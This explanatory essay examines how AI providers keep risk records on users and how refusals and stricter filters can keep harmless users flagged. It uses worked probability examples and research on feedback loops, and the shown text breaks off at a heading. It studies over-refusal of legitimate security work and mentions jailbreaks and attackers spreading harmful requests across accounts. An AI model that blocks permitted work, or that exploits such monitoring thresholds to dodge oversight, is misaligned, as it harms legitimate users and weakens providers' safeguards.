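# Self-reinforcing exclusion when AI assistants keep risk scores on their users

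## What risk records do AI assistants keep about their users, and why?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests because an answer could help someone do serious harm. The companies that run them look at the request and sometimes at the account's earlier requests. They store the results of past safety checks and treat the account's next request more cautiously when those results suggest a risk of harm.

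In a 2026 help article, OpenAI said that if its automated systems marked many of a user's requests as potentially risky, it could run extra safety checks on everything the user then sent to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models. A programmer might trigger these checks by spending a week on the security of a web application in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A request to tidy up a spreadsheet formula would then go through the same check as a request to find a software flaw, and her answers would arrive late or be replaced by a notice that the content can't be shown. The GPT-5.6 models had not yet reached ChatGPT when the article was written, but OpenAI planned to apply the checks across the whole account, so work in Codex could slow down an unrelated question in ChatGPT. The checks were temporary, but more activity of the same kind could prolong them. If she pressed the thumbs-down button, OpenAI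 would use the feedback to improve its systems, but this would not immediately lift the checks.

A *user risk record* is anything a provider stores about how risky a user seems and uses in later decisions. It may be a number, a count of flags, a restricted status or a written note. A *flag* is an automated system's judgement that a request or answer may break the rules, not a final decision that it does. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not, on its own, mean that the company has found a violation. The programmer's account is in a *restricted state*, a period in which an account faces stricter filters, extra checks, a weaker model or refusals because of its record. The account leaves this state when it meets a *clearing rule*. In this case, recent activity must no longer meet OpenAI's criteria for risk, and the temporary period must run out. If the programmer was only testing her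 own employer's software, her flagged requests were *false positives*, meaning that they were harmless but a system judged them harmful. The term also covers a harmless user whom a provider judges harmful. The two errors do not always occur together, since a provider may be right to be wary of one odd request and still be wrong about the person.

### What one flag is worth

The *base rate* for filters of this kind, meaning the share of all cases that are harmful, is low. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with those models, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results automatically. It expected about 8.6 turns in every 100,000 to break its harassment policy, and about 70 in 100,000 to contain sexual content that it disallows. These figures count bad answers, not ill-meaning users, but they suggest how low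 the base rate may be.

Suppose 100 requests in every 100,000 are harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers a rough guide to how accurate a filter might be. It reports a test in which SecureBio, an outside tester, gave the model a set of biology requests with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. A filter with those rates would stop about 83 of the 100 harmful requests, along with 4.7% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 4,700. Fewer than two in every hundred stopped requests would then be harmful.

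Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it stops by mistake. The share of stopped requests that are harmful is then *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)). When *h* is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. An *f* of 4.7% is surely too high for everyday traffic, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens. But if *f* is 0.1%, the filter stops about 100 harmless requests for every 83 harmful ones, so a flag is still wrong slightly more often than it is right. The figures OpenAI gives for the GPT-5.6 monitor are values of *r*. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the monitor caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Nobody can work out from *r* alone how many harmless people it stops.

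One flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and the natural remedy is to wait for several. Suppose a provider restricts an account after five flags in 100 requests (an invented threshold, since the real ones are secret). If each harmless request has a 1% chance of a mistaken flag, and the mistakes are random, only about 0.3% of harmless users reach five flags. But if one user in 1,000 means harm, restricted harmless users still outnumber restricted harmful ones by at least three to one.

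The larger problem is that the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people, because their jobs lead them to send the same sort of request over and over. If 10% of a security engineer's harmless requests set off the filter, she has a 98% chance of getting at least five flags in her next 100 requests. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, lists login code, security test suites, network protocols and binary file formats as triggers that users have reported. It also mentions a user who reported a flag in April 2026 during routine work on the interface of their own program. Such complaints show that false positives happen, but not how often. But most of the listed activities are things that someone might do every working day, and that person's flag count would partly reflect their job.

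### OpenAI's records

When a company builds OpenAI's models into its own products through the API, a programming interface, OpenAI keeps the risk record first on that company. With GPT-5, OpenAI began sorting requests by level of risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high levels gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

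A whole company can thus lose access to the model because of a few of its customers. OpenAI's answer is the *safety identifier*, a stable string that represents one end user. *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, advises them to create it by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) a username or email address, which lets OpenAI link a person's requests without learning the person's name. Developers do not have to send an identifier. If they do, OpenAI can act against that user alone. It can delay an answer until an extra check has finished. After what it regards as a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and every later GPT-5 request that carries the identifier fails. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

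The rules for cybersecurity are gentler. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies to API models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber capability, including the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may withdraw access temporarily, and it mentions a seven-day period. If an organisation uses safety identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only one user, after human review and warnings; otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI acknowledges that the systems are still being calibrated and may flag legitimate security research.

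It seems that OpenAI can keep a risk record without keeping the conversations behind it. Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI does not keep a customer's content. Its cyber rules still apply thresholds for suspicious activity to these customers, by identifier or by organisation. OpenAI does not explain how, but a threshold on repeated activity requires some tally of that activity.

OpenAI has changed how its own products respond to a bad record at least once. In early 2026, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, it sent suspicious Codex requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests to that model until the user obtained special access or the measure expired. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced the extra checks described in the opening example. Users who did not want to wait could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster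 but less capable model, and OpenAI promised that the checks would not switch models without telling the user.

The details of those checks in the opening example hold for mid-2026 but may not hold later. A later, shorter version of the same help article, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API together. It no longer describes account-level checks, what triggers them or how long they last. OpenAI may have dropped the practice or only the description.

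Other documents make it unlikely that OpenAI has given up account-level measures altogether. The GPT-5.6 system card of July 9, 2026 has a section headed "Actor Level Enforcement". OpenAI may send accounts that reach defined risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's overall potential for misuse. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access (a programme for vetted professionals), withhold the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It may act against work that has both defensive and offensive uses when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for such work and accepts that its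 systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

OpenAI kept this section almost word for word for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, but added a restriction for some users. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that accounts the company assessed as higher risk would get a more conservative version of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the same about users "flagged as potentially high risk". The restriction is built into the model, unlike an external filter. OpenAI trained Astra with a second refusal boundary that it can switch on. According to the system card, the model then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that the standard policy allows. The monitors also take in more context for these accounts. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same model and get different answers because of their earlier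 requests.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22, with the safeguards OpenAI had already described for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI warned Astra users that its systems might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, and said it ultimately intends there to be less of this friction.

OpenAI also keeps *safety summaries*, which it introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026). These are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and distinguishes them from the general memory ChatGPT uses to personalise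 its answers. OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, where its documented measures currently rely on thresholds and account status. The tests of GPT-6 Astra on self-harm and violence included a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals across conversations and looks like the same mechanism or its successor.

### Anthropic's records

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published less on the subject. Its article *Our Approach to User Safety* describes detection models that flag potentially harmful content and filters that may block a response when content is flagged. If a user repeatedly violates its policies, Anthropic may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters", which make the detection models more sensitive. It removes them "after a period of no or few violations". Anthropic admits that its safety features may produce false positives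 and false negatives. The article is undated, but it mentions launching products in open beta, which suggests that it is early and may not reflect how Anthropic treats users of its current models.

Anthropic does not explain whether a person confirms violations or whether a flag from a detection model is enough. If flags are enough, clearing a user depends on the same models whose sensitivity Anthropic has just raised, which is a particular problem for harmless users. Users can be cleared with "few" violations rather than none, so a single mistaken flag need not keep them under restriction, though Anthropic does not say how many violations it allows.

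Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) describes how the company detects and responds to misuse. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the answer. It also investigates patterns of violations and may warn users or, in severe cases, close accounts. To watch for harmful cyber activity and misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, it uses hierarchical summarisation, which condenses single interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account. These summaries would count as user risk records if Anthropic kept them and let them affect the account's later requests, but it doesn't say whether it does. They may serve only to start an investigation.

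### The companies' reasons

The companies' main argument is that serious harm takes many requests. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of defence. It hypothesises that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages, and that frequent refusals or bans would hinder them. In cybersecurity, it expects that meaningful help to an attacker would take dozens to hundreds of turns. Attacks become much harder as the turns add up if each one needs a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards. If the danger comes from a series of requests, it makes sense to judge the series as a whole, which requires the provider to keep some information from one request to the next.

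A related argument is that harmful requests can look innocent one at a time. For Astra, OpenAI assumes an adversary who splits a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spreads them over sessions, products and accounts. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of misuse that may be visible only in aggregate. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) says of violence that a message may seem harmless by itself while a longer pattern suggests something worse. It adds that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. The staff can also dismiss a case as low risk.

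Safety summaries give a model context for ambiguous requests. If a user shows signs of harmful intent in one conversation and asks an ordinary-looking question in another, the second gives no cause for alarm without the first. OpenAI argues that context also helps harmless users, since a model that can recognise the rare dangerous case has less reason to be wary in the hundreds of millions of safe ones. A similar argument for safety identifiers is that a provider has to restrict fewer bystanders when it can better tell users apart.

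These are good reasons to keep some history, and they are stronger because filters that look at a single request are weak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber tasks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours. A provider whose filters can be bypassed has reason to track who keeps trying. But account records can miss attackers who divide their work among several accounts, a tactic OpenAI includes in its own threat model. The company tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts and asks API customers to do the same. Still, a determined attacker has every reason to abandon a restricted account, while an honest customer has reasons to stay, so persistent records may weigh most heavily on people who don't try to escape them.

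OpenAI reports a measured benefit only for the safety summaries and the related training. It built test conversations to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the risk built up within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that ran across several conversations, which are the ones relevant to stored records, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates. If 52% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 61% of cases or from 10% to 15%.

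The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations, so a number of them could contain errors. OpenAI also tested everyday chats and found that quality was broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two. This is reassuring for the great majority of users, who give the system nothing to record. But OpenAI reports no result for harmless users who have a mistaken summary.

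### Scores, counts, statuses and notes

OpenAI and Anthropic describe several kinds of risk record, but neither describes keeping a single numeric "risk score" for each user. Some of the records are counts or close to it, such as a high volume of risky requests or repeated high-risk traffic on the API. Others are statuses, such as a blocked identifier or an account under enhanced filters, or notes, such as a safety summary. OpenAI also refers to an account's overall potential for misuse, which could mean either a numeric score or a reviewer's judgement based on several indicators.

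The form of a record affects which mistakes it can contain and how they can be corrected. A numeric score can weight serious requests more heavily than trivial ones and can fall gradually as evidence ages, but a user who learned that her score was 0.7 would not know what caused it. A plain count ignores seriousness and grows with use. At the same error rate, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month collects ten times as many false flags as someone who sends 100. The provider can correct a count by removing the flags that proved mistaken. A status treats everyone who has it alike, however far past the threshold they went, and it may remain after the flags that led to it are gone unless someone lifts it. A note preserves a reason, which a reviewer can check against the original conversation while that conversation still exists.

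OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret most of what an outsider would need to judge these records. OpenAI does not disclose how many flags make a high volume, over what period it counts them, or how it weighs one signal against another. Apart from the seven days on the API, it does not say how long its temporary measures last, and it tells users under account-level checks that no single duration applies to everyone. Anthropic does not say how long its "period" is or how many it means by "few". Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, since an attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it, and OpenAI says that it leaves details useful to attackers out of its public account of the safeguards. But neither company explains whether a flag still counts against the user when an extra check finds the request harmless and lets the answer through, and that omission is harder to defend on the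 same grounds.

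## How can being refused keep a user's risk score high?

A harmless user whose account was flagged by mistake can recover if her later behaviour shows the provider that she is harmless. But that behaviour has to reach the user risk record and be able to lower her score. Refusals, stricter filters and extra checks change what the provider sees next, sometimes in ways that seem to confirm the original suspicion. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data it uses for later decisions.

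Nobody has published a measurement of this loop in an AI assistant. Company documents describe some of the parts, and economists and psychologists have studied similar mechanisms in hiring, trade and everyday judgement. Any claim that the parts form a loop in ChatGPT or Claude is an inference.

### Five routes

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops by whether a decision changes who comes back, what people are really like, the data a system observes about them, the outcome, or the model itself. Their examples come from lending, hiring, policing and recommendation. A refusal by an AI assistant could keep a user's risk score high in five ways, which draw on that list but don't match it exactly. Each depends on a different condition being true of the provider.

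Refusals keep a risk score high most directly by hiding outcomes that could have lowered it. When a provider refuses a request, it has no answer to check and never sees the follow-up questions that might have revealed what the user wanted. Similarly, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, but a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. Statisticians call such data *selective labels* because the true outcome is visible only for cases that received a particular decision. For this to trap a user, answered requests must be the only thing that can lower the score, and the provider must refuse nearly all the requests that might have lowered it.

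A stricter filter causes the opposite problem by producing too much evidence. If a provider makes its filter more sensitive for one account, the filter will flag more of that user's requests even if the requests themselves don't change. Anthropic's enhanced safety filters are a documented case. Similarly, a lender who charges a doubtful borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely. The extra flags keep the score high only if the provider counts them as if they came from the normal filter. They would do little harm if a human reviewer confirmed each violation before it counted, or if the provider adjusted for the change in sensitivity.

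Third, retrying after a refusal may prolong a user's restrictions. People who think a refusal is wrong usually reword the request and try again, and OpenAI advises users to do so if the request is allowed. It suggests narrowing the scope, including only necessary context and, for cybersecurity requests, stating a defensive purpose. In the same article, OpenAI warns that rewording may not work. It does not explain whether reworded requests count as the kind of activity that prolongs account-level checks. If such requests count, a user who follows the advice and is refused again has prolonged her own restriction.

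Other designs treat repetition as a bad sign in itself. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, documents an abuse monitoring system that scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Its example of intent is recurring jailbreak attempts. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a risk score for a whole conversation. One warning pattern is a user repeatedly reframing a restricted request, for instance as hypothetical or as research, and a high enough score can send the conversation to a stricter policy. This is reasonable because attackers do rephrase, but a researcher who is refused and then explains that she is doing research writes much the same text. Her refusals can keep her score high in this way if the provider cannot tell clarification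 from evasion and treats each attempt as new evidence.

The provider may also retrain its classifier on the classifier's own verdicts, which then serve as *proxy labels*, or stand-ins for the true outcome. If last year's filter marked login code as suspicious, and the company trains this year's filter on those marks, the new filter learns the old mistake and applies it to people with clean accounts who ask similar questions. According to Pagan and colleagues, there is no loop through the model if new examples enter the training data in the same way regardless of what the system decided. Independent labels would also help, since a reviewer who has not seen the verdict can contradict it. There is little evidence that assistants' safety filters learn from their own verdicts, and Microsoft rules out one version of the practice. It uses AI reviewers to check flagged prompts and answers, but does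 not train the AI model or other systems on the material they review.

Finally, the user may stop using the assistant. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that understand non-native speakers badly. Those speakers stop using the product, its makers receive recordings only from the people who remain, and the next version may serve non-native speakers even worse. Some users of coding agents may be leaving too. According to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), a summary of reporting by the news site 404 Media, researchers who examine what their own devices send to manufacturers are moving to open-weight models that run on their own computers. This account is second-hand and doesn't include how many have moved, but it shows how a provider could lose the harmless examples it most needs.

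A user who gives up after being refused keeps a bad record only if the record doesn't change while she is inactive. If a rule clears records after a period without flags, not using the assistant is the surest way to clear one. OpenAI's rule for account-level checks appears to work like this. A user who takes a month off may therefore return with a clean account and face the same filter, which has no new information about her.

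### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, the organisational researchers Denrell and March (2001) called the missing-outcome problem the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and never again sits on one, even a cold one. They showed that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what failed ends up biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially new and risky ones.

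*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, begins with the usual example of restaurants. A diner who has a bad meal at a good restaurant does not go back, so she never learns that the meal was unusually bad. A diner who has a lucky meal at a poor restaurant goes back and learns that the restaurant is poor. Mistaken dislike therefore lasts longer than mistaken liking, even among diners who judge every meal fairly.

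Partial avoidance is enough to produce the effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who tries something twice, with results scattered evenly around a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. She tries it ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they average below zero. She then takes the simple average of all her results. Across many learners, the mean of these averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero.

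This happens because more results follow a lucky start than an unlucky one, so they dilute it more. Suppose the first two results average +1, so that they sum to 2. Ten more results with an expected value of zero bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more such result follows, the expected average rises only to −2/3.

A learner who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, only partly avoids the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, in that their beliefs have the same mean as the prior, but most of them still end up too pessimistic. In his simulations of the same sampling plan, 53.4% finished below zero when single results were fairly informative and 57.7% when they were noisier. The average still matches the prior because the pessimists hold milder and less certain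 views than the optimists. A provider's well-calibrated risk score can therefore be accurate across all the accounts that carry it and still leave many harmless people above a threshold.

Denrell's theorem also covers the opposite case, in which a learner takes more samples after a bad start. The bias then changes sign, and mistaken suspicion fades faster than mistaken trust. The same would happen if a provider responded to a flag by examining the account more closely while still serving it, as long as the closer examination used an unbiased measure. An extra check that lets safe answers through comes close to this, but a filter that simply flags more does not.

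In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2022) found the pattern in the field, using records from a large American retailer covering more than a million workers and 27,000 store managers between 2009 and 2016. A hire who stayed at least 12 months counted as a good experience for the manager, and one who quit or lost the job within three months counted as a bad one. After early bad experiences with black workers, managers hired fewer black workers for a long time. The effects of early good experiences, and of early bad experiences with white workers, faded sooner. Benson and Lepage favour the explanation that managers learn by hiring, so a manager who hires fewer people from a group takes longer to discover a mistaken belief about it.

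Another result supports that explanation over simple prejudice. If a bad experience makes a manager too demanding, the workers she still hires should be unusually good. Benson and Lepage found that hiring outcomes did tend to alternate, with better hires following worse ones, though they caution that other causes may also be at work. These managers were forming beliefs about a group, whereas a provider keeps a risk record on one account. A filter that misjudges a whole profession is the closer parallel.

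The kind of evidence a record counts matters as much as how often new evidence arrives. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models an employer who gives a task to one of two workers, one of whom initially seems very slightly better. In some jobs, such as sales, the employer learns mainly from successes. If the favoured worker produces none, the employer's opinion of him falls until the two workers are rated equally, so the small head start soon disappears. In other jobs, such as flying a plane, the employer learns mainly from failures. Each day without a failure improves the favoured worker's standing, and the other worker gets a chance only if the first one fails. In these jobs, the gap in lifetime earnings stays large even when the initial difference is almost zero, and faster learning does not remove it.

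A record made of flags is of the second kind, because it records failures but not requests that went well. The comparison is imperfect, since Bardhi and colleagues find that the spiral depends on a shortage of jobs, whereas an assistant can serve two users at once. But each uneventful answer is still weak evidence in a user's favour, just as each uneventful day is for a worker. Users just below the refusal threshold get answers and can build up this evidence, while users just above it get none, so a tiny difference in a noisy score decides whether a user can improve it at all.

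### Example A: a score that cannot fall

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose that 1% of users are *misusers*, people who would use the assistant to do harm, and that a misuser is 20 times as likely as a harmless user to trigger a certain flag. The provider refuses requests from anyone whose estimated chance of being a misuser is above 10%.

Before the flag, the odds that a user is a misuser are 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by 20, which gives 20 to 99, or a probability of 20/119 = 16.8%. That is over the threshold, so the provider starts refusing. Out of every 119 people flagged this way, 99 are harmless.

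Now suppose the provider served them anyway and checked the results. A served request passes clean with probability 0.99 if the user is harmless and 0.90 if she is a misuser. Each clean request then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so after *n* clean requests they are

(20/99) × (0.90/0.99)^*n*.

The probability is 10.2% after six clean requests and 9.4% after seven, so a harmless user could be back under the threshold within a morning. But if the provider refuses everything she sends and learns nothing from what it refuses, *n* remains zero and her score stays at 16.8% permanently.

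The score of 16.8% is correct for a group of 119 people of whom 20 are misusers. If the provider is making an error, it is settling for that score when seven more requests would have separated most of the group. About 93% of the harmless users would pass all seven, against 48% of the misusers. Serving the whole group would therefore restore access for roughly 92 harmless people and 10 misusers, and a provider that feared those 10 enough might prefer to keep refusing.

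Retrying can raise the user's risk score much further. Suppose she rewords her refused question and the filter flags it again. If the provider treats the second flag as independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 20 again and gets 80%. But the filter has probably made the same mistake about the same question, in which case the second flag adds almost no information.

### Example B: a filter that keeps the count up

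In example A, the provider stops getting new evidence about the user. A record can also stay bad because the provider keeps getting false evidence. Suppose a provider's normal filter wrongly flags 1% of a harmless user's requests and its strict filter wrongly flags 8%. Three flags in a week put an account into a restricted state, where the strict filter applies until the account goes a week without any flags.

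Someone who sends 20 requests a week has a 0.82 chance of a clean week under the normal filter (0.99 to the power 20) and a 0.19 chance under the strict one (0.92 to the power 20). She would rarely enter the restricted state, about once in 1,000 weeks. If she did, the restriction would be annoying but temporary, lasting about five weeks.

At 100 requests a week, the chance of a week with no flags is 0.37 under the normal filter and 0.00024 under the strict one. This user gets three false flags in about 8% of her ordinary weeks, so she should expect to enter the restricted state within three months. To leave it, she must get 100 requests in a row past a filter that wrongly stops one in twelve or thirteen, which would take her about 80 years on average. The long-run share of her time under restriction is the chance of entering divided by the sum of the chances of entering and leaving, which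 is 0.0794 / (0.0794 + 0.00024), or 99.7%. If the provider applied the strict filter to her requests but used the normal filter to decide when to clear her, the share would be 0.0794 / (0.0794 + 0.366), or 18%.

Her behaviour does not change, but on the day the restriction begins her record goes from an average of one flag a week to eight. A reviewer who did not know the filter had changed might mistake the increase for escalation.

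Tolerating a few flags may not help much. If the provider cleared her after any week with at most two flags, she would have a 1.1% chance of being cleared in a given week. With at most eight, the chance would be 59%. So a clearing rule like Anthropic's, which allows "few" violations, could do a heavy user no harm or keep her score high almost permanently, depending on what "few" means and whether the number allowed rises with use. A rate would be fairer than a count here. Microsoft's monitoring dashboard for companies that build on its Azure service shows both. For each potentially abusive user, it lists the number of abusive requests, their share of the total, and an "abuse score" between 0 and 1.

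### An assistant still sees what it refuses

The purest form of example A fits a lender better than an AI assistant. A lender that turns down an application does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. An assistant receives a request before refusing it, so the text is still evidence about the user. If the restricted programmer's next 50 requests concern page layouts and spreadsheet formulas, the provider knows that even if the assistant answers none of them.

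In example A, suppose the provider grades the wording of each refused request instead of a finished exchange. The wording should be less revealing, so assume it looks clean 99% of the time for a harmless user, as before, and 95% of the time for a misuser. The score would then take 15 clean requests to fall below 10%, compared with seven before, but being refused would no longer stop the score from falling.

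*The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) uses a model of trade to show how much this kind of leakage matters. A seller decides each period whether to make an effort that costs *c*. A customer is worth 1 to him, and he continues to the next period with probability *δ*. If customers come, they see whether he made the effort. If they stay away, news of it gets out only with probability *π*. A seller with a good name keeps up his effort whenever *c* is less than *δ*. A seller with a bad name tries to restore it only if *c* is less than *δπ* / (1 − *δ* + *δπ*). The trap is the range between those two thresholds, where one seller stays honest and an otherwise identical one gives up because of something that happened long ago.

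With *δ* at 0.9 and *π* at 0.1, the trap occurs at every cost from 0.47 to 0.90. If *π* rises to 0.5, it occurs only at costs from 0.82 to 0.90. A provider that reads and fairly grades refused requests has something like a high *π*. The parallel is loose because the trapped seller in Levine's model does stop being honest and deserves his reputation, while a wrongly flagged user was harmless all along. She may still lose the incentive to word her requests carefully if she sees that it makes no difference.

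Some evidence about a user appears only if the provider lets the conversation continue. An engineer might ask how attackers get around a certain kind of login, then paste in her employer's code and ask for a patch. The second message would explain the first, but she may never send it if the assistant refuses her first request.

The other limit is that seeing refused requests can hurt the user as well as help, because the provider can add new flags to the record. Both the stricter-filter route and the retry route depend on this. Microsoft's system, for example, draws on harmful content in prompts as well as in answers. Whether seeing refused requests weakens or strengthens the loop therefore depends on whether clean requests count in the user's favour. Published descriptions of these systems are much more explicit about what raises suspicion than about what lowers it.

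### What breaks the loop

The bluntest remedy is to end every restriction after a fixed period and let the old flags lapse with it, so that neither missing outcomes nor false flags can prolong it. Denrell and March found more generally that learners are less biased against new and risky options if they adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but that such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. Expiry has a similar drawback, because it helps misusers as much as harmless users.

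Using the normal filter to decide whether to clear a user avoids much of that drawback. The provider can let the strict filter decide what to answer while the normal filter runs on the same requests and supplies the flags for the record. The extra cost is probably small, because a provider that switches between two settings already has both. The table extends example B to a misuser who sends 100 requests a week and has at least 10% of them flagged, again with invented numbers.

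| When the restriction ends | Harmless user, 20 requests a week | Harmless user, 100 requests a week | Misuser, 100 requests a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a week with no flags from the strict filter | 0.5% of time restricted | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| After a week with no flags from the normal filter | 0.1% | 18% | almost 100% |
| After one week, whatever happens | 0.1% | 7% | 50% |

The strict filter restricts the busy harmless user and the misuser almost equally, so restriction no longer helps the provider tell them apart. The normal filter keeps the misuser restricted and leaves the harmless user unrestricted most of the time. A fixed one-week restriction affects the harmless user least, but it also leaves the misuser unrestricted half the time.

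Neither remedy corrects the normal filter. The security engineer whose job sets it off on 10% of her requests will be scored like a misuser, whatever her intentions, unless the filter improves or there is other evidence about her.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can end one of its restrictions themselves. The German trade site KIberblick reports in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) that when a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5 or one of the Fable models as cybersecurity-related, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8. The session stays on that model until the user switches back with a command. She does not have to build up a clean history first, so this restriction cannot reinforce itself, though another flagged request will send her back to the older model.

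Requests on unrestricted topics can help lower a user's risk score if the provider counts them. Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) makes a comparable point that bad first impressions are more likely to change for people who are frequently exposed to others. A provider that refuses a user's cybersecurity requests but still answers her questions about tax and cooking similarly stays in contact with her. But this evidence is weak, because misusers ask about tax and cooking too. If an everyday request passes clean with probability 0.999 for a harmless user and 0.998 for a misuser, the user in example A needs about 600 clean requests to get below the threshold. If the extra checks or refusals cover the whole account, the user may lose even this slow way of lowering her score.

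Outside evidence can lower the score much faster. In example A, a single fact that is twice as likely to be true of a harmless user as of a misuser would lower the score from 16.8% to 9.2%. Proof that she works for a security company might lower it much further. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme brings in this kind of evidence, although OpenAI says that approval is not automatic and that other safeguards still apply to approved users. Human review can also bring in outside evidence about a single flag. Microsoft's reviewers may confirm or correct a classification, and the company usually gives customers a chance to explain unless the abuse is severe or recurring. It advises companies that use the abuse score to combine it with "enriched signals" to check whether a user is truly abusive before they slow or suspend the account. These measures counteract the loop because they add evidence that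 the original flag did not affect. A reviewer who sees the score first and then reads only the flagged requests gives much weaker protection.

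## What can a provider learn about requests it refused?

A provider has to judge requests it never answered if it wants to correct a user's risk record, retrain a filter or count the filter's false positives. It usually still has the text of those requests, but it doesn't know what would have happened if it had answered them.

Let *X* be everything the provider has recorded about a request, including its wording and the user's risk record. Let *D* be 1 if the provider serves the request and 0 if it refuses, and let *Y* be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The provider knows *X* and *D* for every request but learns *Y* only when *D* = 1, so its labels are selective. From them it can estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability that a served request with a given *X* is harmful. It needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability for all requests with that *X*, served or refused.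 The two are equal only if refused requests with that *X* are harmful as often as served ones.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use bail as an example in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The judge may also notice things that aren't recorded, so a released defendant and a jailed one can differ even if their records are identical. Lakkaraju and colleagues address this by using differences between judges. A provider with a single filter has no such differences to use.

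Lenders face the same problem, and they use *reject inference* to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit and saw 169 defaults. The bank had turned away the people it thought most likely to default, so the 4.2% default rate among accepted applications is weak evidence of how the other 5,780 would have turned out. Reject inference is common, but *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls its benefits questionable. The most important case is when rejection is linked to repayment in ways the applicant's file does not capture, and there the result depends on expert judgement that nobody can test.

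In medicine, the related problem is *verification bias*, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. A diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients. Doctors tend to follow up positive results, so the illnesses the test missed stay hidden. An AI provider has the opposite problem, because it can inspect the requests its filter let through and find the harmful ones, but it does not find out which of the stopped requests were harmless.

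### What counts as harmful?

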